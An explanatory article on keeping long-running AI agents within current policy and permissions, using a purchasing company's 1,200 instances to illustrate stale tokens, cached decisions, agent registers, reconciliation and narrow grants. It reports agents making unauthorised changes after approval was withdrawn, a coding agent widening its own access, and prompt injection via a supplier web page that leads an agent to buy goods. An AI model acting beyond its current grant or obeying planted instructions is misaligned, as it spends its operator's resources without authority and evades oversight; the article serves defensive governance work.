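# Rogue and stale AI agents: keeping running agents within their current policy and permissions

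## What a running agent consists of and how it falls out of date

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model selects actions and other software carries them out, such as opening files, sending messages, placing orders or changing records. The organisation that deploys an agent, its operator, decides what the agent may do and can change that decision at any time. Such changes cause little trouble for a chatbot that answers one question and stops. But an agent that runs for days can keep acting under rules its operator has replaced or with permissions its operator has withdrawn, and some agents keep running after everyone has forgotten them.

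Operators manage each instance, one running copy of an agent with its own task, memory and credentials. They use a control plane, the systems that register, configure, authorise and stop instances. Each instance holds a grant, which is permission to perform certain actions on certain resources. An instance can be stale, orphaned or rogue, and none of these terms implies intent. A stale instance is registered with the control plane but acts under rules or a grant that has been replaced. An orphaned instance still runs or holds credentials after its owner or purpose is gone. A rogue instance runs outside the control plane or acts beyond its current grant.

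Suppose a company has 400 purchasing agents, and each hands parts of its work to two sub-agents. Each sub-agent is a separate instance, so the company runs 1,200 instances in all. Each instance makes six tool calls a minute, or 7,200 across the fleet. A tool call is a request to an outside program, such as a catalogue or an ordering system. An instance shows what it may do by presenting an access token, a digital credential that lasts 60 minutes. The gateway between the agents and the ordering systems stores each policy decision for 5 minutes. Until noon, version 7 of the company's policy allows an instance to spend up to $5,000 on an order. At noon, version 8 replaces it and cuts the limit to $500, but one second later the 1,200 instances are still unchanged.

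### The parts of an agent, and which of them an operator can change

*Trustworthy agents*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, distinguishes four layers of an agent (model, harness, tools and environment) and attributes the agent's behaviour to all of them together. Public discussion mostly concerns the model, the trained network that reads and produces text. The harness is the software that connects the model to everything else, and a good model can still do damage if its harness is badly configured. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), the harness consists of the loop that repeatedly calls the model, the tools, the management of what the model reads, and the guardrails.

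The operator's instructions reach the model through the harness, usually when an instance starts, and tend to stay in place while it runs. *Managed Agents*, a developer guide distributed with a software package, describes a hosted service where every change to an agent's behaviour creates a new version. New sessions use that version, while running sessions keep the one they began with. If the purchasing company wrote the $500 limit into a new version at noon, the limit would apply only to instances that started afterwards. On such a service, running instances become stale by default when the operator changes the agent, without any fault or oversight.

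An operator can change some parts of a running agent. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, the documentation for running agents on its platform, an operator can replace a session's tools, connections to outside tool servers and permission policies without creating a new agent version. The session must be idle, so the operator has to interrupt a working one first. The new list replaces the old one entirely, which removes any entry the operator leaves out. The change applies only to that session, so an operator who corrects every live session but not the underlying agent will still start new sessions with the old settings. Anthropic also notes that a session can be idle while a workflow run is still open, so an idle session has not necessarily finished its work.

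Memory is harder to reach because the agent writes much of it. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents whose behaviour depends on stored state, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) include lists of open tasks, permissions, credentials, records of consent, and triggers for acting unprompted in memory, along with remembered facts. They warn that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because the retrieval system ranks it higher. Only 72 of the 435 works they coded dealt with authority, meaning what entitles a piece of stored state to influence an action. Less research has gone into getting agents to stop relying on a memory than into getting them to remember.

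Credentials and policy sit partly or wholly outside the agent. An operator can edit the central policy or stop issuing tokens at any time, and either change takes effect immediately where the operator makes it but later elsewhere. Sub-agents add to the delay because each may have its own memory and credentials. Passing part of an instance's authority to another instance is called delegation. A sound system applies attenuation, the rule that a delegated grant may be narrower than its parent but never wider. This keeps a sub-agent's grant within the parent's grant as it stood at the time of delegation. If the parent's grant is narrowed later, whether the sub-agent's grant narrows too depends on how the company built its tokens.

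*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's competence, affordance and authority, which an operator can easily confuse. Competence is what the agent can infer or plan. Affordance is what the harness lets it express, for example through an order form with a field for the amount. Authority is what the surrounding system will permit. Version 8 reduces authority and leaves the other two unchanged. At 12:01 a purchasing agent can still work out that a $3,200 order is a good deal, and the form still accepts that amount.

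An agent can also fall out of date when it changes but its grant stays the same. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that a user authorised to diagnose a failing test. The agent later replaces a local test routine with one that uses the network. If the grant persists, the changed agent keeps access that the user approved only for the earlier version. They therefore propose that a grant should list the kinds of change under which it stays valid, and that any other change should suspend it, even if the next action is small. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety evaluations. An evaluation of version 17 of a harness remains genuine and unexpired after the agent moves to version 18, but it may no longer apply to the running system. Not every change matters in this way, and both papers allow for evidence that covers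 the new state, though the operator must show that it does.

### One tool call at two minutes past noon

At 12:02 one of the sub-agents is about to order pump parts for $3,200. The model receives its instructions, notes from memory and the results of earlier calls as one long text, and it produces a structured request with the name of the ordering tool, the supplier, the part and the amount. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats this output as a proposal that another component has to decide on. The first stored answers have already influenced the request by then. The instructions date from nine in the morning and give the limit as $5,000, and a note in memory repeats the figure, so nothing the model has read suggests a smaller order.

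The harness looks up the ordering tool in its own configuration, which may hold a permission policy from the start of the session, and attaches the access token. Many tokens are signed statements that name the issuer, the holder, the actions covered and the expiry time. A service can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This makes the check fast, but it also means that if the issuer later changes or withdraws a permission, tokens already issued are unaffected. This token was issued at 11:40 and services will accept it until 12:40. If it includes the spending limit, that limit is $5,000. Static keys, the simplest credentials, are worse. Surapani and colleagues point out that anyone who has a static key can use it, and that somebody has to revoke it by hand.

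The request now reaches the gateway, which is the enforcement point, where requests are allowed or refused. The gateway queries a separate policy service, which compares the request with the rules in force and returns a decision. To avoid a query for each of 7,200 calls a minute, the gateway reuses recent decisions. At 11:58 it stored a decision that this instance may place orders of up to $5,000. It can reuse that decision until 12:03, so it allows the order.

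A gateway is one of six enforcement points that Surapani and colleagues identify. The others are a guard next to the model, a guard in the software that coordinates sub-agents, a wrapper around a single tool, the boundary of the operating system or sandbox, and the service that owns the resource. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is less able to stop a call, because the call can take another route. A check at the resource is hard to avoid but often has only the identity of the credential holder to go on, without the task or the person behind it. They propose using several layers. When an operator issues a new policy, however, each added layer is another component that may still hold version 7.

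Finally, the ordering service writes the order into its records. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, show how a limit can be lost just before this point. A user permits one particular message to one recipient, the system translates that into a general permission to send mail, and the mail service then correctly validates the general permission. An ordering service that checks only whether a token is genuine has the same weakness, and would accept the $3,200 order even if every upstream component had version 8 in its description of the job.

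An agent can also lose its authority between the last check and the write. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release, after which the owner revokes the release's only approval. The files, destination and specification stay the same, so a check that nothing has changed succeeds, and the service delivers the release without authority. The supplier, part number and price of the pump parts are likewise the same at 12:02 as at 11:59. Santos-Grueiro found that the approval component of LangChain, a library for building agents, and the development kit of OpenHands, a coding agent, both execute an approved call without rereading the approval. In one test with LangChain, the owner's facts changed between request and execution in 23 runs, and all 28 resulting writes went through without authority. The model had no turn in which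 to react, so a more careful model would have made no difference. A version that repeated the check refused all 28 writes.

An in-flight operation is an action that has started but not finished when the agent's authority ends. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) repeats a requirement from earlier work that a system must either complete such an operation in strict order before the withdrawal of authority or check it again when it takes effect. Zhou and Zhang add that revoking the agent's credential does not cancel a request that has already reached the service that executes it, so the operator has to deal with that service.

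Finally, the result, "Order accepted: $3,200", enters the agent's context and perhaps its memory as a recent example of what works. Ding and colleagues describe this hazard for stored procedures, which an agent derives from one success and may reuse where they no longer fit.

### Authority can lapse while the policy stands still

Even if the company had left version 7 in place, its agents' authority would still have gone out of date as they worked. Surapani and colleagues call this authorization decay. Authority that was right at one point in a task becomes stale, excessive or unclear because the task has ended, the user has changed the instructions, or the object has become more sensitive. They write that a call that is valid as a task's first step "may be invalid as its fiftieth step". A purchasing agent reaches its fiftieth call in a little over eight minutes, and one 60-minute token covers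 up to 360 calls.

*Lingering Authority* (2026) illustrates the process with a small programming job, in which an agent has to copy a timeout setting from one source file into a second. At the start it needs only the first file. It then requests access to the second, receives it under an existing rule, and makes the edit. After the edit, the agent no longer needs the extra access, so the system withdraws it. If the agent could still use that access, it would have lingering authority. Similarly, a purchasing agent would have lingering authority if it were given access to a supplier's price agreement for one negotiation and nobody revoked that access when the negotiation ended.

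An agent can fall out of date even when none of its components change. Zhang and Zhang give the example of an agent that moves from editing and testing code to publishing it. The model, harness and tools are the same, but the next action affects other people and may be hard to reverse. They conclude that the phase of a task should be one of the conditions of a grant of permission. A token's expiry time is a poor substitute, because a token can outlive the task, or expire partway through it and force a renewal that doesn't check whether the original purpose still holds.

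### How an instance outlasts a change

The following table applies this to the purchasing company after noon.

| What survives | How version 7 lives on in the fleet |
|---|---|
| Unexpired token | A token from 11:59 carries the $5,000 limit until 12:59. |
| Cached decision | The gateway reuses an answer from 11:58 until 12:03. |
| Old instructions in memory | An agent's notes give the limit as $5,000, and it plans its orders accordingly. |
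| Delegated token | A purchasing agent receives a new grant while its sub-agent keeps a token derived from the old one. |
| Queued or scheduled job | An order that passed its check at 11:50 leaves the queue at 18:00. |
| Second copy of a credential | The operator deletes a key from the central store, and a copy on a test server still works. |
| Forgotten deployment | A trial installation from last spring is missing from the register and never receives version 8. |

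The cached decision expires automatically by 12:05 and the token by 13:00, unless something renews them on the old terms. A delegated token usually has an expiry time too, though a sub-agent that can renew its own token may keep it valid. The other four have no expiry time, so a note in memory, for example, will still be readable in a year.

At least one agent product, OpenClaw, has run a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy. The case comes from 17 security advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected from three agent products, each describing a since-fixed flaw in which an approval did not match what the software then executed. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered the action. In the other five, including the OpenClaw case, the approval survived a relevant change. These advisories are weak evidence of how common the fault is, since vendors publish only what someone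 finds and reports. Ding and colleagues note that authority given to a scheduled action last week may not extend to today, and they found hardly any work that tests for this.

An operator cannot update a forgotten deployment, because it is not on any list. Surapani and colleagues use the term shadow agent for an assistant, script or automation that can call tools but that the organisation has never registered. It typically works with a person's own access rights or a shared key. The services it calls record only the key, so nobody can tell from their logs that an agent made the call. Surapani and colleagues also observe that heavy approval procedures drive people to set up agents this way.

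### Hard cases for the three definitions

The sub-agent that ordered pump parts at 12:02 is stale because it correctly followed out-of-date instructions. But the order also exceeds the limit in force, so on a literal reading the instance has acted beyond its current grant and is rogue as well. The most practical way to separate the two cases is to check the action against the version the instance is still running. If that version allows the action, the instance is stale and the operator should bring it up to date. If that version doesn't allow it, as when an instance that has loaded version 8 still places an order for $3,200, the instance is rogue, and the operator should stop it before investigating.

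An otherwise obedient agent can make unauthorised changes because its information is stale. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 office-type tasks under the standing instruction to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a condition, and the receiving service did not check. When nobody told the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised changes in 25 of 36 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30, Gemma 4 in 34 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B in 26. Claude Fable 5 did so in 17 of the 22 runs that its provider did not block. These totals overstate the agents' carelessness, because some had no way to discover that the approval or condition had changed. In the 14 runs per model where rereading the records would have revealed this, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 and Sonnet 5.5 in 9.

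A plain notice of the change cut unauthorised completions to one for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the two Claude models, though Gemma still had 10 and Qwen 15. Giving the agents a tool to look up the current status helped only those that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34 of 36 runs and fell to 2 unauthorised completions, while Sonnet 5.5 fell only from 30 to 22. These were short tasks on local test services, so the rates will not carry over to a purchasing department, but the ordering probably will. Telling an agent about a change works better than relying on it to look up the status, and for the weaker models neither is enough without a check at the service.

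In the second case, an instance has an owner, an entry in the register and the current policy version, but it places a $700 order because the ordering service checks only the signature on the token. The instance is still rogue, because registration shows only that the operator knows about it, not what it does. Conversely, an orphaned instance can be fully up to date, with version 8 loaded and every order under $500, and still be buying parts for a project that closed in the spring.

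Planted instructions are the hardest case to classify. For example, a supplier's web page might contain an instruction for any agent that reads it to order a batch of filters, and a purchasing agent might comply. Security engineers call this prompt injection. If the filters cost $2,000, the instance has exceeded its grant under version 8 and is rogue, even though someone else planted the instruction. If they cost $450, the instance is neither stale nor rogue, but it has used a valid grant for someone else's purpose. Surapani and colleagues class this as a form of the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of a party that has none. A narrower grant might have prevented this purchase, but updating or revoking old permissions would not have.

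In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) drew the boundary elsewhere. Their voluntary guide, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) for advanced AI. It defines an SI control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. According to a footnote, actions that result from prompt injection, or from a model that someone has deliberately tampered with, count as instructed, and the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The filters therefore fall outside the definition, whatever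 their price.

The lawyer Frances M. Green, writing in the National Law Review, considers "uninstructed" the critical word because it focuses the inquiry on whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. She also contrasts a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with a cybersecurity incident in US law, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's system without direction, but a control incident need not involve computer security. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

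So the agencies classify an event by its cause, whereas stale, orphaned and rogue describe an instance's relation to its rules, its owner and its grant. An instance's status therefore doesn't determine whether its actions count as a control incident. The registered agent's $700 order could be one, if the sum counts as significant and no one directed the purchase. The stale sub-agent's order for pump parts most likely is not, since the operator's own instructions allowed such orders, although an operator who has replaced an instruction arguably no longer directs anyone to follow it. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and say only that the practices may also apply to those who deploy them. A purchasing company also needs a separate count of stale and orphaned instances, because if it used the definition as its sole threshold for reporting,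 it could find nothing to report at noon while all 1,200 instances were still free to spend ten times the limit.

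## Registering running agents and finding those that are missing from the register

The purchasing company can count its stale and orphaned instances only if it knows which instances are running. It needs a register, a list of every instance it has allowed to run. It also has to compare the register with other records, because an unregistered instance can only appear in those.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to keep a trusted register, periodically reconcile it with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key not in the register. NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May. The agencies don't specify how often to reconcile the register or which records to use, so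 operators have to decide both.

### What a register entry holds

The entry for the sub-agent that ordered the pump parts might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Instance identity | PA-217/2 | Finding the same instance in credential lists and access logs |
| Accountable owner | A named buyer, with a deputy | Asking someone whether the instance should still be running |
| Purpose | Spare parts for the pump overhaul | Judging whether an order belongs to the job |
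| Model, harness and policy versions | Model release, harness 18, policy 8 | Finding stale instances |
| Grants | Orders of up to $500 from approved suppliers | Knowing what to withdraw |
| Parent instance | PA-217 | Finding sub-agents when the parent's grant changes |
| Last contact | 09:58 today | Noticing an instance that has gone silent |
| End date | 30 November | Forcing a decision to renew or retire |

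Most published designs for agent registers aim to help agents find each other. In *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026), a proposal for connecting large numbers of agents, each agent's profile covers its identity, organisation, network location, credentials, capabilities, interfaces, resource needs and status. Heartbeats, short messages that a running program sends at regular intervals, keep the profile current. *AONA* (2026) also proposes using heartbeats to track whether an agent is online, suspended or deleted. To decide whether an instance should still exist, an operator needs to know its purpose, parent and end date, which are of little use in helping agents find each other.

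The register must also be hard to forge. According to the *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026), an identity record should be signed, versioned and traceable to a decision by whoever governs the network. Without such a record, others cannot tell an accepted agent from an imitation or a stale copy. For the purchasing company, this means recording who approved each entry and when, and preventing instances from editing their own entries.

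The harness can report versions and last contact automatically, but people have to enter the owner, purpose and end date and update them when they change. Microsoft's *Configure and Apply Agent Lifecycle Management* therefore recommends rules for what happens when an owner leaves, how long an agent may be inactive before it is switched off, and what triggers a review. If an agent changes owner, an administrator reassigns it and starts a new review. Many organisations have not settled who is responsible for their agents. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, which found that responsibility for how agents authenticate and what they can reach was fragmented.

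An agent's status in the register has to affect what the running instance can do. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a register on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, where a search returns only published agents and leaves out drafts and deprecated ones. The paper calls this form of governance "operationally enforced", but it restricts only programs that use the search. A program that already has a deprecated agent's address can still call it, and the deprecated agent can still use any valid token it holds. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) filters candidates by lifecycle state and expiry before returning a search result and again before a program uses it. This catches more ineligible agents, but only for programs that go through the search service. To stop a retired agent from placing orders, the company has to pass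 the agent's status on to the gateway and the ordering service.

### Why each instance needs its own identity

If all 1,200 instances shared one key, nobody could tell from the ordering service's log which of them had ordered the pump parts, and revoking the key would stop all of them. If an agent runs under a buyer's login, the log lists its orders as the buyer's, the agent can do everything the buyer can, and closing the buyer's account may stop work that other people depend on.

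*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires every agent to have exactly one unique identifier and a credential cryptographically tied to it. It calls static keys an antipattern, partly because they carry no identity. The language model must never have access to the credentials, so that planted instructions cannot lead it to disclose them. The paper's six authors work for companies that include Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has adopted the draft and continues it under another name, so the requirements may still change. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is at an earlier stage and is still collecting comments on a concept paper, according to its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

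SPIFFE, an open specification for giving identities to workloads (pieces of running software), is the usual example of a working system. SPIRE is a program that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how SPIRE issues an identity. An operator writes an entry on a central server that names the identity and lists the conditions a workload must meet to receive it. Every machine runs a helper program, which SPIRE calls an agent although it involves no AI. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on, for instance with a document from the cloud provider that the server checks with the provider. The server then sends the helper the entries that apply to that machine, along with signed certificates.

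When a purchasing instance starts, its harness requests an identity from the helper. The helper uses the operating system to look up which process is calling and its properties, then compares them with the conditions. The harness presents no password, so there is no secret to store with the software or copy to another server. Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, gives the example of a payments service that must run on a machine in a particular security group, in a particular part of the cluster, and under a specified service account and software image. If everything matches, the helper provides a certificate and a private key. The ordering service checks the certificate's signature and expiry time, as it does with a token, and also checks that the caller holds the matching key. Certificates last an hour by default and SPIRE replaces them automatically, so a stolen one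 soon becomes useless.

SPIFFE does not automatically give every agent instance its own identity. It defines a workload as software with one configuration and one purpose, and a workload may have many running instances. If the company starts all 400 purchasing agents from the same image under the same service account, they meet the same conditions and receive the same identity. The company could give each instance a separate service account, but if a harness runs a parent and its two sub-agents inside one process, the helper can still identify only the process, not the individual agents.

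The identity check also covers only the program and where it runs, not its memory, so an instance whose notes still give the limit as $5,000 passes. An identity does not determine what its holder may do either, since Vega puts authorisation outside the scope of both projects.

The company's gateway can also obscure which instance placed an order. It ends the instance's secure connection and opens its own to the ordering service, whose log may then list the gateway as the caller for every order. Kasselman and colleagues describe this problem and name proof tokens as one remedy. The harness signs a short statement about each request with the instance's private key, and the gateway forwards the statement with the request. The ordering service can then check which instance made the request, and a thief who copied the statement could not use it for a different order.

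### Comparing the register with other records

No single record lists every live agent, so the company needs several comparisons with different blind spots.

| Compare the register with | Finds | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials the company has issued | Identities without an entry, and entries without a credential | Copies of deleted keys, and several instances behind one key | Instances that have just started, or that are idle and have let a token lapse |
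| Workloads in the company's cloud accounts | Running programs without an entry, and entries with nothing running | Laptops, test servers, vendors' platforms, and sub-agents inside another program | Ordinary software that resembles an agent |
| The services' own access logs | Unregistered callers, wherever they run | Instances that make no calls, and agents that use a person's login | People's scripts, and gateways that appear as the caller |
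| The required versions | Stale instances | Instances that report wrongly or keep old limits in memory | Instances with permission to finish a job on the old version |
| The check-in schedule | Crashed or disconnected instances | Unregistered instances, which have no schedule | Network faults and long-running calls |
| The list of current staff | Credentials whose owner has left | Closed projects whose owner is still employed | Owners who have changed name or department |

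The access logs are the most useful of these for finding forgotten deployments, since an agent that buys anything has to contact an ordering system. If a service logs only a key and a time, however, its logs will show that something unregistered is calling but give little help in finding it. Kasselman and colleagues require each record to include at least the agent's authenticated identifier, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the action, the decision, the time, a number that links related requests, any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any withdrawal of access with its cause.

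Version check-ins have the opposite weakness. They are detailed, but they come from the harness being checked. A harness that has downloaded version 8 may report that version while the instance continues a session that began under version 7. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. The purchasing company can search the ordering service's log for orders above $500 that were accepted after the last old token and stored decision expired. Any such order was placed through a component that does not apply the new limit, whatever version the harness reports. The section on moving running agents to a new policy version covers how an operator chooses the oldest version it will accept.

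An unregistered instance can run for up to the full interval between comparisons before anyone has a chance to notice it. At six tool calls a minute, it can make 8,640 calls between daily comparisons and 360 between hourly ones. Hourly comparisons also raise more false alarms, because more of the differences are instances that have only just started or stopped. One remedy is to run the comparison every hour but alert staff only to differences that appear twice in a row, which delays alerts about real problems by another hour.

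### A reconciliation of the 1,200 instances

Suppose the company moves its fleet to version 8 overnight and runs all six comparisons at ten the next morning. The register contains 1,200 active entries. Tokens last 60 minutes, so every working instance should have received one in the past hour.

The token issuer's records show 1,193 identities in that hour. Of these, 1,187 match register entries and 6 do not, which leaves 13 entries without a recent token. The cloud provider lists 1,197 running containers, one for each instance. Of these, 1,191 match entries, and the other 6 belong to the same unregistered identities. So 4 of the 13 entries without a recent token have a running container, and 9 do not. The 4 instances are waiting for a manager's approval, and their tokens have lapsed in the meantime, which is harmless. The other 9 have finished their work, but nobody has closed their entries.

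Four of the six unregistered instances started two minutes ago, and their entries appear in the register while staff are still investigating them. The other two are sub-agents. A deployment script gave them identities but never registered them. They run outside the control plane, so they are rogue even if every order they have placed was within the limit.

The ordering service's log shows calls made with a static key that appears in neither of the other records. The calls come from the network address of a test server, where 3 instances from last spring's trial installation are still running. The credential comparison could not find the key because the operator had deleted it from its central store, and the test server is outside the company's cloud accounts. The log does not show that 3 instances share the key.

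Of the 1,191 registered instances that are running, 1,186 have checked in during the past 15 minutes. Of these, 1,155 are on version 8 and 31 are on version 7, which makes those 31 stale. The other 5 have not checked in, but the access log shows orders from all of them within the last ten minutes. They are therefore still running, but their version is unknown, and the company should treat them as stale until it can show otherwise. The 9 finished instances have also missed their check-ins, so this comparison raises 14 alarms, of which only 5 need attention.

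Finally, comparing the register with the personnel list shows that the owner of 4 purchasing agents left in August. Including their sub-agents, 12 instances are orphaned. All 12 have valid tokens, run where they should and report version 8, so only this comparison finds them. Somebody has to take ownership of them or retire them.

Of the 1,200 instances running, 1,191 are registered and 9 are not (6 in the cloud and 3 on the test server). The register also contains 1,200 entries, but 9 of them have no running instance. A manager who compared only the totals would find no discrepancy, so operators have to match identities one by one.

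### Refusing unregistered agents

Reconciliation finds an unregistered instance after it has started. The agencies' other rule, refusing any agent or key not in the register, would have stopped the 2 sub-agents and the 3 trial instances at their first request. It would also have stopped the 4 new instances whose entries were added two minutes late. A company that adopts the rule therefore has to write the entry before it issues the credential, and deleting an entry by mistake will interrupt real work.

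The trial installation sends its orders straight to the ordering service, so a check at the gateway would miss them. Either the ordering service has to check the register itself, or the company has to close every route that bypasses the gateway.

Refusing unregistered agents does not stop an attacker from misusing a registered one. In a hypothetical case from the guidance, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and examines the permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the requests come under a trusted identity. The agent could have had a complete and accurate register entry throughout, but narrower permissions would have limited the damage. The agencies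 advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would seem to exclude approving payments.

### How often organisations find unknown agents

The best-known figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The Alliance, a not-for-profit body that promotes security practices for cloud computing, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Of these, 82% said their organisation had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% said this had happened several times. These results don't establish that 82% of enterprises still have unknown agents, as the title suggests, because organisations may have since registered the agents they found.

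Respondents most often found such agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language model platforms (47%), followed by developer-created workflows and online business software with built-in automation (40% each). Many of these places are outside a company's own cloud accounts, so comparing the register with cloud workloads alone would miss the agents there.

In the same survey, 68% expressed high confidence in their view of their agents, and 82% had found unknown agents. If both percentages refer to the same respondents, at least half were in both groups. The Alliance considers the two results contradictory, but they need not be. A security team that searches well will find unregistered agents and may be confident because it does, while a team that never searches will find none.

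When an agent exceeds its task, 38% of respondents require a person to approve the action, 24% require a log entry, and only 11% block the action automatically. Approval can prevent harm if the harness waits for it. If only a log entry is required, the action goes through and someone may read about it later. A separate survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), found that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. The full report on the January survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), adds that 59% clearly document what their agents are for, so about four in ten organisations may lack one of the most basic fields of a register entry.

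Both surveys had sponsors with an interest in the results. Token Security, which sells software for discovering and managing agents, paid for the January survey and helped write the questionnaire, although the Alliance's staff analysed the answers. Zenity, another vendor of agent security, commissioned the second. Each respondent described a whole organisation, and nobody checked the descriptions against registers or logs. People also differ on what counts as an agent. *Enterprises are in time to trust phase*, a report on another Cloud Security Alliance survey, attributes some of the estimated numbers of agents to confusion over the definition. The 82% is decent evidence that security teams commonly come across agents they did not know about, but the purchasing company cannot use it to estimate how many to expect.

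### Agents that an outside vendor runs

Many companies use agents that run on a vendor's platform. A company cannot list the vendor's workloads, and it receives the agents' check-ins only if the vendor forwards them. Otherwise, it has only its own logs, which show the credentials it has issued to the vendor and the requests that have reached its services.

These logs often fail to distinguish one agent from another, and Carleton (2026) explains why in *Workload Authorization Grant*. Users of such platforms create agents as needed, perhaps one for each chat channel or software project, and an agent may last for months. But the person who creates an agent usually has no authority to issue credentials for the services it will use. So in practice all the customer's agents share one credential, and the services cannot attribute an action to a particular agent. Carleton works at Anthropic, but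 the document is an early personal draft with many unfinished sections and does not represent the company's position.

Carleton proposes that the platform sign a short statement for each agent, containing a permanent identifier that the platform never reassigns. An administrator at the customer decides once to trust the platform's signature. After that, any agent can exchange its statement for an access token from the customer's authorisation server. The customer's logs would then show each agent separately, a large improvement on a shared credential.

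However, the proposal conflicts with the agencies' advice. Carleton's draft requires the authorisation server to accept an agent it has no record of until the agent requests a token, as long as a trusted platform vouches for it. Under the agencies' rule, the server would refuse that agent. The draft partly resolves this conflict by allowing the platform to add the agent to the customer's identity system when it makes its first request. The customer then has an entry for every agent, but each entry is created because the agent requested access, and the customer may not have approved an owner or a purpose for it. The customer can keep some control by deciding which properties of an agent lead to which permissions, so that an unfamiliar agent receives a token that permits very little.

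Retirement is harder for the customer to see. When the vendor retires an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it, and its access ends once the last statement and the last token have expired. Statements are valid for five minutes in Carleton's example, and the purchasing company's tokens last 60 minutes, so an agent retired at noon could keep its access until 13:05. The customer gets no signal that the agent has been retired, so a retired agent looks the same as an idle one in the customer's logs.

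The customer can ask for more in its contract, such as a daily list of live agents with their versions, owners and end dates. It would have to trust the vendor for much of this list because it cannot inspect the vendor's harness. But if agents have separate identifiers, the customer can compare the list with its own token log. If an agent appears in the log after the vendor has reported it retired, the vendor needs to explain why.

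## Deciding what a grant allows

The register lists the grant of the sub-agent that ordered the pump parts as "orders of up to $500 from approved suppliers". Staff can read this limit, but a gateway or ordering service can't enforce it until the company writes it in a form that the software can compare with each request. The company has to decide which limits to write down, where to keep them, and what happens to them when one instance passes work to another.

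Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant from an approval, in which a person confirms one sensitive operation or extends the grant. An operator who issues a wide grant needs few approvals, while one who issues a narrow grant needs either many approvals or rules that decide most requests in advance.

### The fields of a grant

The table sets a narrow grant for the sub-agent beside "purchasing: write", a single broad permission for the same job.

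| Field | Narrow grant | "purchasing: write" |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | PA-217/2 | Whoever presents the token |
| For whom | The buyer responsible for the pump overhaul | Not stated |
| Action | Place an order | Any change, including cancelling orders and adding suppliers |
| Resource | The order book for spare parts | Every purchasing system that accepts the permission |
| Limits on parameters | At most $500 an order, three named suppliers, delivery to the main plant | None |
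| Purpose | Parts on the overhaul's parts list | Not stated |
| Number of uses | Four orders | Unlimited |
| Right to delegate | None | Not stated |
| Expiry | 17:00 today | Whenever the token expires |

An instance whose only limit is $500 an order could commit $3,000 a minute by making six calls a minute. The narrow grant also limits the number of uses, which caps the total at $2,000, and its expiry time limits how long anyone can misuse any remaining uses.

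Purpose is the hardest field to check, because a service receives an order but not the reason for it. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) has the person who starts a session declare the task and the resources and actions it may involve beforehand, and the agent cannot alter that declaration. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) lets the model state a purpose with each request and checks that purpose against a list of permitted ones. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao concede that a stated purpose does not prove good behaviour and only prevents an agent from using a token issued for one purpose for a different one. The purchasing company is better off tying the purpose to something a program can look up, such as the overhaul's parts list.

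These fields have an effect only if some component compares them with the values in the actual request, and common software for building agents often omits this comparison. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none of them checks the amount or the recipient against a policy before carrying out a call. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) similarly reports that three of four popular frameworks don't confine agents and the fourth confines them only partially.

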